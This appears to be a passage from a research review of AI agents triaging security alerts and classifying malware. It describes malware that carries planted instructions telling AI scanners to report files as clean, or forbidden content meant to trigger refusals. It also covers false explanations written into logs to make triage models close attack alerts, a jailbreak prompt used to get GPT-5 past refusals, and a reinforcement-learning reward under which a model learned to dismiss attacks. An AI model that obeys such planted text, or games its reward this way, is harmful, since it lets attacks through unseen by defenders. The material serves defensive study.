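Nobody could write that program without first seeing the labels, and it would work poorly in a real SOC, because outdated links and badly written software cause web server errors too often to escalate each one. But the comparison shows that the sample never required an agent to tell a hostile web error from an innocent one, which is the hard part of the job. The test mostly measured whether GPT-4.1 considers an alert about web scanning worth an analyst's time.

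Some analysts would say that dismissing a real attack alert is often reasonable. Strangers constantly scan public websites, and a busy team may close the resulting alerts on purpose. Of the attack alerts, 126 come from a program guessing the names of hidden folders on the web server and 94 from a search for weaknesses in its WordPress site. The two-rule program would miss only the other five, three from a scan of network services and two from the intruder gaining administrator rights. The last two matter more than all the scanning alerts, but two cases are too few to show how agents handle such alerts.

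Direct-Prompt closed 40.4% of the 225 alerts, all of which came from one campaign. It escalated the other 134, so an analyst would almost certainly have learned of the attack. A 40% chance of closing each alert would be much more dangerous in an intrusion that raises only one or two. The sample contains no such intrusion, and the team did not test the five approaches on any other scenario.

The 40.4% figure is therefore weak evidence about other SOCs. The findings about behaviour probably generalize better, since they come from comparing the same agents on the same kinds of alert with and without evidence in hand. But they too come from one model and mostly from two kinds of alert.

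*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fairer rule-based baseline for language-model triage. It scores alerts by simple rules of thumb, such as how rarely an alert type occurs and how many different rules fire on the same machine within a short time. The method uses no language model and needs no training. The paper tests it on eight collections of alerts, including AIT-ADS, whose labelling procedure ALERT-BENCH follows. On average, a random attack alert ranked above a random false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% when alerts were sorted by severity. ALERT-BENCH's agents have not yet been compared with this baseline.

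### A model that removes false alarms and attacks together

In November 2026 Canale, who also tested file classifiers on unfamiliar compilers, published an experiment with a language model at the end of a complete detection system. Canale measured the loss in whole attacks rather than alerts, so a campaign that triggered many alerts counted only once.

Outsiders cannot study a large technology company's logs, so Canale wrote a simulator modelled on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. The simulated company has 200 employees with 343 devices, 23 services on 166 machines, and 35 types of log that record about 415,000 events a day. The simulator injects 26 types of attack, including a compromised laptop, an employee who abuses emergency privileges, and the theft of an AI model's weights. It also produces harmless activity that resembles the attacks, such as emergency repairs and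 nightly backups.

Conventional software first combines weak signals about the same person, machine or service into alerts. The language model then receives each alert, along with up to 25 of the underlying events and background information on the people and devices involved. It returns a verdict, a confidence score and a list of the events it relied on. If the verdict is "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the system closes the alert and no analyst sees it.

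Canale tried Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, and Gemini 4 on a low reasoning setting. The scored part of the run lasted a day and a half and contained 73 attacks. The conventional software raised alerts on 39 of them, so those were the only attacks the model could dismiss.

| System | False alarms per day | Detected attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software alone | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
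| With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| With Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 (31%) |
| With Gemini 4 and search tools | 9.3 | 9 of 39 (23%) |

Gemini 4 and Flash-Lite each removed about 90% of the false alarms. Gemini 4 also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed it part of an attack. An attack counts as lost only if the model closed every alert about it, and Gemini 4 lost 12 of the 39 attacks. Because the sample is small, the true loss rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 46% for Gemini 4 and from 29% to 59% for Flash-Lite, so the test doesn't establish that the larger model is better.

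Both models cited only events that were in the alert. On real attacks, more than half of the events they cited belonged to the attack, but the models judged them harmless. Rerunning Flash-Lite did not help, because it gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts. Without the tables that show who owns which device or account, the share of all attacks that still had an alert after Flash-Lite's triage fell from 30% to 21%.

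The model misses 31% of attacks, which is close to what a SOC would miss if it left a random 28% of its alerts unread, the lowest survey estimate, and judged the rest perfectly. The model takes far less analyst time. But a SOC that reads all its alerts would miss attacks its analysts might have caught if it relied on the model instead.

Canale's simulated company of 200 people has about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real one would, so about a third of the alerts Gemini 4 closed showed an attack. That share would be tiny in a real company, but the proportion of attacks dismissed wouldn't fall with it. Canale also gave the system complete logs and identity records, which real companies rarely have.

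Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3 4B, on 1,208 labelled alerts, using ordinary training on correct answers. The trained model wrongly closed 27% of alerts about attack types it had seen in training, compared with 45% for Flash-Lite. When Canale withheld ten attack types from training, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about those types.

Canale then continued the training with reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for its answers. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point and closing an attack cost 1 point. Sending an attack to an analyst earned half a point and sending a false alarm earned nothing. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, the expected rewards are

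closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

sending to an analyst: 0.5p

Closing an alert earns a higher expected reward when the chance that it is an attack, p, is below 0.4 (the point where 1 − 2p equals 0.5p). A model that learned to maximize this reward would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. In all six training runs, the model closed more attacks of the withheld types, between 43% and 86% of the alerts about them. Canale considers the incentive a likely explanation but has not proved it, and each run had few effective updates. By contrast, a second round of ordinary training cut wrongful closures of the withheld types to 13%.

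These losses occurred when the model could close any alert based on its own confidence. Canale's final design, which uses fixed rules to limit what the model may close, lost far fewer real attacks.

### Tests in which agents rarely miss

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, March 2026) reports much better results on its own test, SIABench. The triage part of SIABench has 135 alerts from network intrusion detectors, 55 triggered by attacks and 80 by harmless traffic. The model gets each alert with a recording of network traffic, can use analysis tools, and must say whether the alert is a true or false positive.

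| Model | Attacks called false alarms (of 55) | Harmless alerts called attacks (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 34 |

The three stronger models date from 2025 and GPT-4o mini from 2024. The best two missed between 2% and 5% of the attacks, but the test included only 55 attacks, so GPT-5's true miss rate could be as high as 15%.

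The recordings make the task easier than triage in a SOC. The researchers cut them into pieces of about 10,000 packets and separated hostile from harmless traffic before generating the alerts, so a model that notices anything hostile in a recording can answer correctly without connecting it to the alert. Many of the attacks were also easy to notice, such as password guessing and floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a server. GPT-5 refused some of the work at first, so the researchers used a prompt that overrides its restrictions to get it through every scenario. A SOC that used GPT-5 without such a prompt might receive no verdict on some alerts.

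The same models did worse on the benchmark's 25 longer investigations, each with several questions about one incident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% of the questions in an average investigation and got every question right in 8 of the 25, compared with 5 for GPT-5.

As with public malware collections, a model may have already seen the test material. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports a check for this on BOTS v1, an old and widely used set of SOC exercises. Given only the questions and no logs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each scored about half of the available points, while Claude Fable 5 scored 15%. SIABench's two traffic collections are also public, but a verdict on network traffic is probably harder to memorise than the answer to an exercise.

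In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (April 2026), Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov attached an invented alert, "Suspicious behaviour", to two half-hour stretches of logs from the same web server, one with an attack and one without. In their workflow, a model picks from a short menu of prepared searches, a second call to the model summarises the results, and a third gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. They ran this 100 times per model on each half-hour.

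Without the searches, no model called the attack malicious. With them, GPT-5 mini did so in all 100 runs, Claude 3 Haiku in 94, Qwen3 in 95 and Gemma 3 in 81, and no model called the attack benign in more than 4 runs. But all 400 runs concern a single attack, which included 286 failed logins to one account, and the models had instructions to look for repeated login failures. The runs show that the models are fairly consistent, but not how many different attacks they would miss. GPT-5 mini also answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs on the harmless half-hour, so a SOC that used it would have closed nothing and saved no work.

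Some samples are even smaller. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect precision and recall for a triage agent on six alerts, four of which were attacks. An agent that misses 40% of attacks would still catch all four about 13% of the time.

Of the tests in which agents scored high, the most demanding comes from Amazon Web Services. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) replayed patterns from real incidents in test cloud accounts and had the company's own agent investigate 794 cases, 475 of them attacks. The agent had to look up the evidence itself, and it missed only 14 attacks (3%). It also escalated 85 of the 319 false alarms (27%). The paper estimates from operational data that experienced analysts under time pressure catch 85 to 90% of attacks and reject 70 to 80% of false alarms. By that estimate, the agent misses fewer attacks than people do and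 escalates about as many false alarms, but no analyst worked through the same 794 cases.

### What CORTEX's scores imply

Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX, their team of cooperating agents, on investigations from real companies, which none of the other tests used. They posted the results in September 2025, and their prompts specify GPT-5 mini, released the month before. CORTEX reached an F1 score of 0.78 on alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools and 0.61 for a single model without tools.

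They published no recall figure, but their other numbers are enough to work one out. They give an F1 score of 0.86 for alerts that did not need action and a false-positive rate of 14.2%. Call the total number of errors e. An F1 score equals twice the correct answers divided by twice the correct answers plus e. CORTEX therefore made 1.77e correct escalations and 3.07e correct closures. The false-positive rate divides the errors into 0.51e wrong escalations and 0.49e wrong closures, and so

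recall = 1.77 / (1.77 + 0.49) ≈ 78%

CORTEX thus closed about 22% of the alerts that needed action, compared with 31% for the single agent with tools and 35% for the model without tools.

The paper defines its false-positive rate unusually, as a rate among alerts that the system called non-actionable, but the calculation uses the ordinary definition because it fits the paper's results. All three systems were presumably tested on the same alerts, so the share of alerts needing action must be the same for each. That share comes out at 39% for all three under the ordinary definition, but at 39%, 42% and 43% under the paper's.

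"Needing action" also differs from "being an attack". Many of CORTEX's procedures apply a fixed company policy, such as escalating whenever someone removes a login safeguard from an established account. The policy for PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, requires action on malicious code only if an administrator ran it. An agent that follows this policy will close an alert about malicious code run from an ordinary account, and the score may count that as correct.

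### Why the results differ

| Test | Model | Where the evidence comes from | Attacks tested | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues, Direct-Prompt | GPT-4.1 (2025) | The agent searches | 225 alerts, one campaign | 40% | 0.1% |
| Canale, unrestricted | Gemini 4 (2026) | Up to 25 events supplied | 39 | 31% | 10% |
| Wei and colleagues, CORTEX | GPT-5 mini (2025) | Set look-ups for each type of alert | Not published | 22% | 14% |
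| Jajodia and colleagues | GPT-5 (2025) | Traffic recording supplied | 55 | 5% | 0% |
| Begimher and colleagues | Amazon's own agent (tested 2026) | The agent searches | 475 | 3% | 27% |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | GPT-5 mini (2025) | The right half-hour of logs supplied | 1, run 100 times | 0% | 100%, as "uncertain" |

Agents miss fewer attacks when they have evidence to read. GPT-4.1 missed far more attacks when its searches returned nothing, and the agents tested by Eilertsen and colleagues went from no correct verdicts on the attack to between 81% and 100% once they had search results. But Canale's models missed 31 to 44% of the attacks even though they were given the evidence, while Amazon's agent had to search for it and missed 3%. The harmless activity in Canale's test was meant to resemble the attacks, so the events the models saw often fitted both explanations. In SIABench, the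 recording was usually enough to tell whether an attack had happened.

Much of the remaining difference comes from how readily an agent closes an alert. Direct-Prompt escalated about one harmless alert in a thousand and missed two attacks in five. Amazon's agent escalated more than one harmless alert in four and missed one attack in 34. At these rates, in a SOC with 10,000 alerts and 50 attacks, Direct-Prompt would send analysts about 30 attacks and 10 false alarms. Amazon's agent would send them 48 or 49 attacks and about 2,650 false alarms, which would take about 440 hours to review at ten minutes each. It is therefore hard to tell from the miss rate alone whether a SOC could use an agent.

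The base rate matters for the same reason as with files. Attacks made up between 18% and 60% of the alerts or cases in these tests, except in the two half-hour periods used by Eilertsen and colleagues. No test came near the fraction of a percent that SOCs often report, so none shows how an agent behaves after thousands of harmless alerts in a row.

Newer models probably help, but the tests above don't isolate that effect. Testing different models on ALERT-BENCH with Direct-Prompt's method would, but Tsegai and colleagues tried other models only with AIDA. *LEGION* (2026), a November benchmark in which agents search noisy logs on their own, reports that frontier agents recovered 91 to 96% of the findings in an attack. This shows that current models can search well, but the agents only had to reconstruct attacks, not decide whether an alert deserved attention. Gemini 4, the newest model in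 the table, missed 31% of attacks when it had to decide whether to close or escalate alerts.

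## Can an attacker influence the verdict?

In the tests described so far, nobody designed the attacks to mislead the classifier. A real attacker can do that by changing how a malicious program looks without changing what it does. If the classifier is a language model, the attacker can also try prompt injection, placing text in the material under analysis to influence the model. In laboratory tests, both methods have produced wrong verdicts, and prompt injection has also stopped models from answering. Since 2025, researchers have found several pieces of malware containing text meant for an AI analyst, but their reports don't document any case where such text deceived a security team.

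### Changing how a program looks

A classifier that examines a file without running it measures only the file's contents. Much of that content has no effect on what the program does, and many different sequences of instructions do the same job. An attacker can therefore change what the classifier measures without changing the program's behaviour.

This works because those measurements are only statistically linked to malware. For instance, MalConv, the raw-byte model in Canale's tests, had learned to recognise compilers. If a model treats an irrelevant trait as a sign that a file is harmless, an attacker who discovers the trait can add it to malware.

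In the best-known case, from July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber, a Sydney security company, made known malware pass as harmless to CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network. The network relied too heavily on certain details of a file, and the researchers exploited this without rewriting the malware. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, they reported success with all ten of the top malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

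CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports a success rate of about 85% for the bypass, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. The notice rates the effort for an attacker as low.

BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, responded three days after the disclosure. It disputed that the bypass was universal, saying the technique defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. It also added tampering checks to the software that measures files, strengthened the model to detect when a few features carry too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

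The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the published version of the attack and make similar ones harder to find. It still expected attackers to be able to exploit the remaining features, because neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, had proved easy to deceive. It warned that the same method would probably reveal weak points in other vendors' products, and advised those vendors to keep signatures and fixed rules alongside machine learning.

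Later studies found large differences between products and between disguises. In 2026, Canale tried several published disguises on MalConv, and they worked on at most 1% of files. Changes computed with full access to the model's internals worked on 2.6% to 16.8% of files, depending on how extensive the changes were.

Commercial products combine several kinds of detection, so a disguise that defeats one model may not defeat the product. *PhantomCall* (2026) tested this with 5,029 malicious programs its method had altered to mislead two research classifiers. Each of three commercial antivirus engines missed 14% to 18% of them. According to the study, the engines caught the rest because they also examine many traits that the disguise doesn't change.

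Files altered by an older method passed the same engines at almost the same rates, 15% to 16%, so some of these files may have passed for reasons unrelated to the disguise. The Microsoft Defender test also scanned the files without running them, so it did not test the product's monitoring of running programs.

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that most of ten leading antivirus products resisted disguised files well, though some were weaker. Of the about 70 engines on VirusTotal, some missed many of the files fairly consistently, so strong resistance in one vendor's product is poor evidence that another vendor's will resist too.

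Newer tools have this problem too. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that scanners of add-ons for AI agents passed most malicious add-ons after the researchers disguised them.

### Malware with text for an AI analyst

An AI scanner gives the model an instruction, such as to judge whether a file is dangerous, followed by the file itself. Cohen (2026) explains in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* that the model receives both as one run of text and has no dependable way to tell where the instruction ends and the file begins. This makes prompt injection possible, because text in the file can act as an instruction. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, uses the broader term "AI-analysis evasion" for techniques that malware authors develop to obstruct or defeat automated AI analysis.

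The first publicly documented attempt appeared in June 2025, when somebody in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal. The program contained text instructing any AI model reading the code to drop its task and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the program as unfinished, perhaps a test or a component of something larger.

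Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, gave OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 a program containing an attempted prompt injection. Both models ignored the injected text and continued their analysis. Check Point's *AI Evasion* (2025) also reports that the company's own AI analysis system classified the file as malicious and noted the injection. Check Point considered the text crude, so its failure is only weak evidence that better-written attempts would fail.

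A year later, similar text turned up in a large attack on package registries. The Shai-Hulud malware family began in 2025 as a worm that infected packages and then used their maintainers' accounts to publish more infected versions. Zscaler ThreatLabz's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) reports that its code became public on 12 May 2026, so anyone could have launched the later attacks. A wave on 8 June compromised 37 files in 19 PyPI packages. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* (2026) reports 473 affected package files on npm and PyPI since 1 June.

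Analysts described the aim of the text in these packages differently. Zscaler's post, which relies on an analysis by the security company StepSecurity, describes an instruction to report the package as clean. The sample Cohen examined for the security company JFrog contained material about weapons, which a model's safety rules would lead it to refuse. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) quotes an analysis that found both fake instructions and forbidden subject matter in one file.

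Evidence from the registries themselves shows only that attackers intended to influence the verdict. Zscaler ThreatLabz lists a false clean verdict as "observed", but its evidence is the instruction in the file, and it names no scanner that followed it. Socket, the scanning company that funded the npm study, detected the PyPI wave on 8 June, so the text did not hide the packages from every defender.

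SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a backdoor for Apple computers that researchers at the security company SentinelOne attribute with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The program steals browser data and passwords and gives its operator remote control. It also carries 38 fabricated system messages, most about technical failures. The researchers believe the messages are meant to convince an AI agent that its session is breaking down, so that it aborts, shortens or refuses the analysis. They report no test of whether this works.

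The most recent case, GuardBreaker, comes from an attack on a target in Ukraine. *GuardBreaker* (2026), by the security company ESET, describes a script written to install a program that downloads further malware. The script included a decoy request for help with a nuclear weapon, apparently so that an AI scanner would refuse to read on. ESET attributes the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* reports that the group usually targets the transport and energy sectors and has passed its victims on to Sandworm, a unit linked to Russian military intelligence.

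ESET concludes that the group expected its target to use AI in its defences. Its article shows the intent but gives no evidence that any scanner stopped reading. ESET also mentions an npm package whose author apparently tried to exceed the amount of text a model can process, which would leave the malicious part unexamined.

### A benign verdict or no verdict

The program Check Point found was meant to get a benign verdict, whereas GuardBreaker and macOS.Gaslight were meant to prevent any verdict. To get a benign verdict, an attacker has to make the model reach or report a false conclusion about code it has read, but preventing a verdict only requires stopping the analysis. Even a model that recognises malware may refuse to discuss it.

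A wrong benign verdict is hard for a SOC to spot because it looks like the thousands of correct ones around it, and it may come with a convincing explanation. A refusal is easy to recognise and count, so it becomes a missed attack only if the software treats "no answer" as "nothing found".

Suppose 1,000 malicious packages reach a scanner. Attackers have made its model refuse 200 of them, and it wrongly clears 7% of the other 800, which is 56 packages. If the scanner lets refused packages through, 256 get in, compared with 56 if it holds them for another check. Zscaler ThreatLabz and Cohen therefore advise that a refusal should never count as a pass.

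JFrog's test shows that such refusals do happen. Cohen gave the same Shai-Hulud file to several models in common setups: chat applications, APIs, a coding agent and a local computer. No model called the file safe, but some returned no analysis.

| Model | How it was used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Every way Cohen tried | Blocked |
| Gemini | Programming interface | Blocked |
| Gemini | Chat application | Identified the malware |
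| ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Qwen | Not all in the same way; Qwen ran locally | Identified the malware and the planted text |

Cohen attributes the split to whether a separate safety filter stood in front of the analysis. Such a filter checks a model's input and output, and replaces the answer with a refusal if either looks forbidden. Gemini's results support this explanation, since it recognised the malware in one setting and gave no answer in the other. In the blocked cases, the answers were already pointing out the suspicious code and the planted text when the filter cut them off.

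A SOC therefore can't judge its exposure from the model's name or benchmark scores, and has to test the exact configuration it uses. The evidence comes from one file, and Cohen doesn't give the number of runs. He also expects the results to change as vendors adjust their filters. Still, this is the only incident above in which the text had a measured effect on a model. The test didn't include a production scanner, so it doesn't show that any package got through because of a refusal.

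An earlier study found no effect from similar text. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to make obfuscated code readable. Some versions of the code contained text the program didn't use, including false comments, legal threats and references to weapons. In all seven tests of such text, the model dismissed it as unused code or a prompt injection and finished the task.

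The two results only appear to conflict. Guzmán Lorenzo's test involved reconstructing the code of a harmless physics simulation, whereas Cohen's file was live malware. The tests were also run about two months apart, with different wording and possibly different filters. Guzmán Lorenzo worked alone and ran each of these tests once, and seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 40%.

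In the same study, Claude could refuse without any planted text. It refused in all three runs on readable code that contained working malware-like functions, and in all five runs on harmless code when the prompt presented the task as a security matter. The subject of the work can therefore trigger a refusal, as with the GPT-5 refusals in SIABench, so a refusal alone doesn't prove that an attacker planned it.

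False labels affected Claude more than planted text did. When Guzmán Lorenzo gave parts of the simulation misleading names, Claude kept the wrong names in its reconstructed code in all 13 runs of the basic test on two programs. On the physics program, it kept them even though its own comments usually described the code correctly. It also kept them in nine further runs on that program in which it was told to check the names and, in some runs, warned that they might be hostile. Claude did correct names that suggested malware, and the study did not ask for a malicious or benign verdict, but the results show a model accepting false information that it had the means to reject.

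### False explanations in the logs

False information has a clearer effect on alert triage. Many log entries contain text from the user or program whose activity they record, so an attacker can write part of the evidence. Canale measured what happens when an attacker uses this text to mislead Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4, the models from the simulated company.

Direct instructions to the model rarely worked. Canale ran the same attacks with and without them, and the added text led Flash-Lite to close one attack but did not lead Gemini 4 to close any.

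Canale then used another language model as the attacker. It wrote a false but plausible explanation for the suspicious activity, received only the verdict, and tried again if the triage model had not closed the alert. Canale left out attacks whose alerts the triage model had closed without a false explanation. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
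|---|---|---|
| Attacks the attacker could try to explain away | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any false explanation | 19 | 4 |
| Remaining attacks | 27 | 24 |
| Of these, closed after one attempt | 6 (22%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed after all attempts | 15 (56%), up to eight attempts | 4 (17%), up to four attempts |
| Closed after all attempts, with a policy limit | 30% | 8% |

With the false explanations, Flash-Lite closed 34 of the 46 attacks (74%), up from 19 (41%) without them. Gemini 4 closed 8 of 28 (29%), up from 4 (14%). The stronger model was harder to mislead, but its error rate still doubled. Part of Gemini 4's increase may be due to chance, because it sometimes gives a different verdict on the same alert when Canale runs it again.

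Real attackers usually can't see a SOC's verdicts, so the figures for one attempt are probably closer to ordinary conditions. But an attacker who can buy the same product or call the same model could practice in private, which makes the figures for later attempts more relevant. Canale's attacker was a small model with a limited budget, and a stronger one might do better.

The triage models' prompt already included an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data. That instruction helps against text that gives orders, but not against a false explanation, which is the kind of data the model has to weigh. An analyst who sees that a colleague approved some unusual activity for an emergency repair will also take that into account, but the analyst can ask the colleague. Pandey and Bhujang, whose 2026 study Canale cites, likewise found that misleading context succeeded against an AI-assisted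 SOC where direct orders failed.

The policy limit in the table is a fixed rule outside the model. It lets the model close an alert only if the model's stated confidence is at least 0.9 and the risk score from the conventional software is below 0.9. The rule roughly halved the attacker's success against both models.

Canale's complete design did better. Conventional software sends the riskiest alerts directly to analysts and links related activity, so one attack often raises several alerts. The attacker had four attempts at hiding each of seven attacks. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of them, but both had raised another alert that the attacker's text couldn't reach, so analysts would still have learned of all seven. With only seven attacks tested, the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as about 40%.

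### What defenders can do about it

One precaution is to separate the material being analyzed from the model's instructions. Cohen recommends clearly marking the file as data, and Zscaler ThreatLabz recommends keeping package content out of the part of the prompt that holds the scanner's instructions. SentinelLABS advises developers to be ready to keep hostile content away from the model entirely. Marking the file as data should make any instructions inside it less effective. It doesn't solve the refusal problem because, as Cohen points out, a safety filter examines the whole input however the prompt divides it. It also did little against Canale's false explanations.

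Text planted to instruct a language model or make it refuse to answer doesn't have that effect on fixed detection rules. Several warning signs in the Shai-Hulud package could be found without AI. One was a command that ran on installation, although the package was supposed to contain only type definitions, which don't need to run anything. Cohen advises teams to keep such checks running whatever the model concludes.

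Fixed rules also depend on appearance, so a disguise can defeat them. Apple's built-in malware protection recognised the macOS.Gaslight file, but its rule matched only that exact file's fingerprint. The static engines on VirusTotal still did not detect the file in late June, a month after its upload.

Running the file in a sandbox gets around a disguise because the program still has to do its harmful work. Ji and colleagues built a system that runs add-ons for AI agents in isolation and tracks where sensitive data goes. It detected 97% of the attacks in a benchmark, with a 2% false-positive rate, and 87% of malicious add-ons collected from real use. If one add-on in 100 were malicious, the benchmark rates imply that only about 33% of its flags would be correct, so many would need another check.

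A sandbox also records only what a program does during the run. The program Check Point found checked for signs of a sandbox and stopped if it detected any. UAC-0099 has used malware that checks for analysis tools. The macOS.Gaslight operators supply the program's configuration only when it runs on a victim's computer, so a sandbox that ran the file alone would probably record little. A sandbox run that shows no malicious behavior is therefore weaker evidence than one in which the program steals something.

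Defenders can also treat an attempt to manipulate the analyst as evidence of malice. Ordinary software has little reason to contain instructions to a malware scanner, and Cohen argues that such text is evidence about the file whatever verdict the scanner returns. Check Point's AI system did this in 2025, when it listed the injection attempt among its findings. An attacker who adds crude instructions then makes detection easier.

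Text in a file that tries to influence an AI is a strong but not conclusive sign that the file is malicious. Security researchers keep samples of such text for testing, and a developer might put it in harmless code to stop AI tools from copying the program. Guzmán Lorenzo's test files contained such text and were harmless. A SOC that quarantined every such file without review would block some legitimate work, though probably not much.

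False explanations in logs have no comparable sign. The text that misled Canale's models resembled engineers' everyday notes and contained no orders or forbidden content. To recognise it as false, someone has to check it against a source the attacker doesn't control, such as the record of approved repairs or the engineer named in the log.

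## What do analysts do once the AI has given a verdict?

Many organisations have an analyst review the classifier's verdict before a case is closed, and count on that person to catch its mistakes, including any verdict an attacker has influenced. The protection depends on how carefully the analyst checks after reading the verdict. In a randomised trial Microsoft ran in 2025, analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict on a malicious email missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who saw the same kind of email with no verdict.

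### Automation bias

Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how language models rely on other software, uses these standard terms. An analyst makes an error of commission by blocking the accountant's harmless installer because the AI classified it as malicious, and an error of omission by not pursuing the password-spraying alert because the AI raised no concern.

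Researchers first studied both errors in aviation and jobs that involve monitoring automated equipment. *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) applies this work to SOCs, drawing on a 1998 study of decisions in highly automated cockpits and a 2005 study of air traffic controllers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people in those settings overlooked problems that a conventional automated system had failed to flag, and also acted on its incorrect advice. The report finds evidence of the same bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis.

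Parasuraman and Manzey offered an influential explanation in a 2010 review covering aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the review traced over-reliance to how people divide their attention. Someone with many things to watch gives less attention to whatever a usually reliable machine is already handling. If that is right, over-reliance is likely in a SOC with a long queue and a mostly accurate classifier.

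The size of automation bias varies a good deal between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did work resembling their real jobs. An experiment on professional analysts doing ordinary triage is therefore better evidence than most of this literature.

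### How Microsoft tested its email agent

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports such an experiment. Bono, who works at Microsoft, recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company. Each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. For each email, the analyst could open a folder containing screenshots, the message's source text, sanitised attachments and a list of links. The analyst then had to answer "malicious" or "not malicious" and could not go back. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups.

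| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | What the analysts saw of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| Aware | 56 | Emails the AI called malicious came first | Its verdict, a short explanation and its accuracy |
| Blind | 59 | Same as Aware | Nothing, and they didn't know that an AI had sorted the queue |

The emails came from a random sample of 93, of which expert graders judged 11 malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono introduced errors to study. To create a missed attack, he changed the verdict on a malicious email to harmless and attached an explanation written for a harmless email of the same type. For example, he gave a fake Microsoft 365 message the explanation from a genuine one. He created ten missed attacks and, by a similar method, five false alarms.

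In each queue, the agent's verdicts were correct for four malicious and 19 harmless emails, and the other two emails were a planted miss and a planted false alarm. The agent's precision and recall in the trial were therefore both 80%, close to what Microsoft measures internally on large samples. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Both figures matched the queue exactly, so these analysts had been accurately told that about one in 20 "not malicious" verdicts was wrong.

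### Analysts deferred to "not malicious" verdicts

The table gives the share of wrong answers in each situation. Bono published the rates only for the Aware and control groups.

| Email | AI's verdict | Aware group wrong | Control group wrong | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious (correct) | 12% | 18% | No |
| Malicious | Not malicious (planted miss) | 46% | 17% | Yes |
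| Harmless | Not malicious (correct) | 14% | 35% | Yes |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted false alarm) | 54% | 48% | No |

Each analyst saw one planted miss, so the percentages correspond to 26 of 56 analysts in the Aware group and 9 of 52 in the control group. With groups this size, the true gap could be from about 12 to 46 percentage points.

A "not malicious" verdict from the AI made analysts more likely to clear an email whether or not the verdict was right, so it helped when the email was harmless. Analysts without the AI called 35% of harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% for analysts who saw the AI correctly clear them.

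Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. The Aware group confirmed false alarms only six points more often than the control group, and it spent 53% more time on malicious emails, about 2.8 minutes each against 1.9. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but two seconds is too short to open a folder of evidence and judge an email.) The extra time is good evidence that analysts did some work of their own. The finding on false alarms is weaker because, given the sample, the true difference could be anything from 13 points fewer errors to 24 points more. The control group also got nearly half of these emails wrong without any AI, so the emails must have looked suspicious to begin with.

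Part of the 29-point gap on planted misses may have come from the order of the emails. The AI moved flagged emails to the front, so the Aware group always saw its planted miss among the last 20, while the control group could see it anywhere. Analysts who notice that the later emails all look harmless may relax, whatever verdict they see. The Blind group had the same order but no verdicts, so its error rate on those emails would separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, but the paper doesn't report it.

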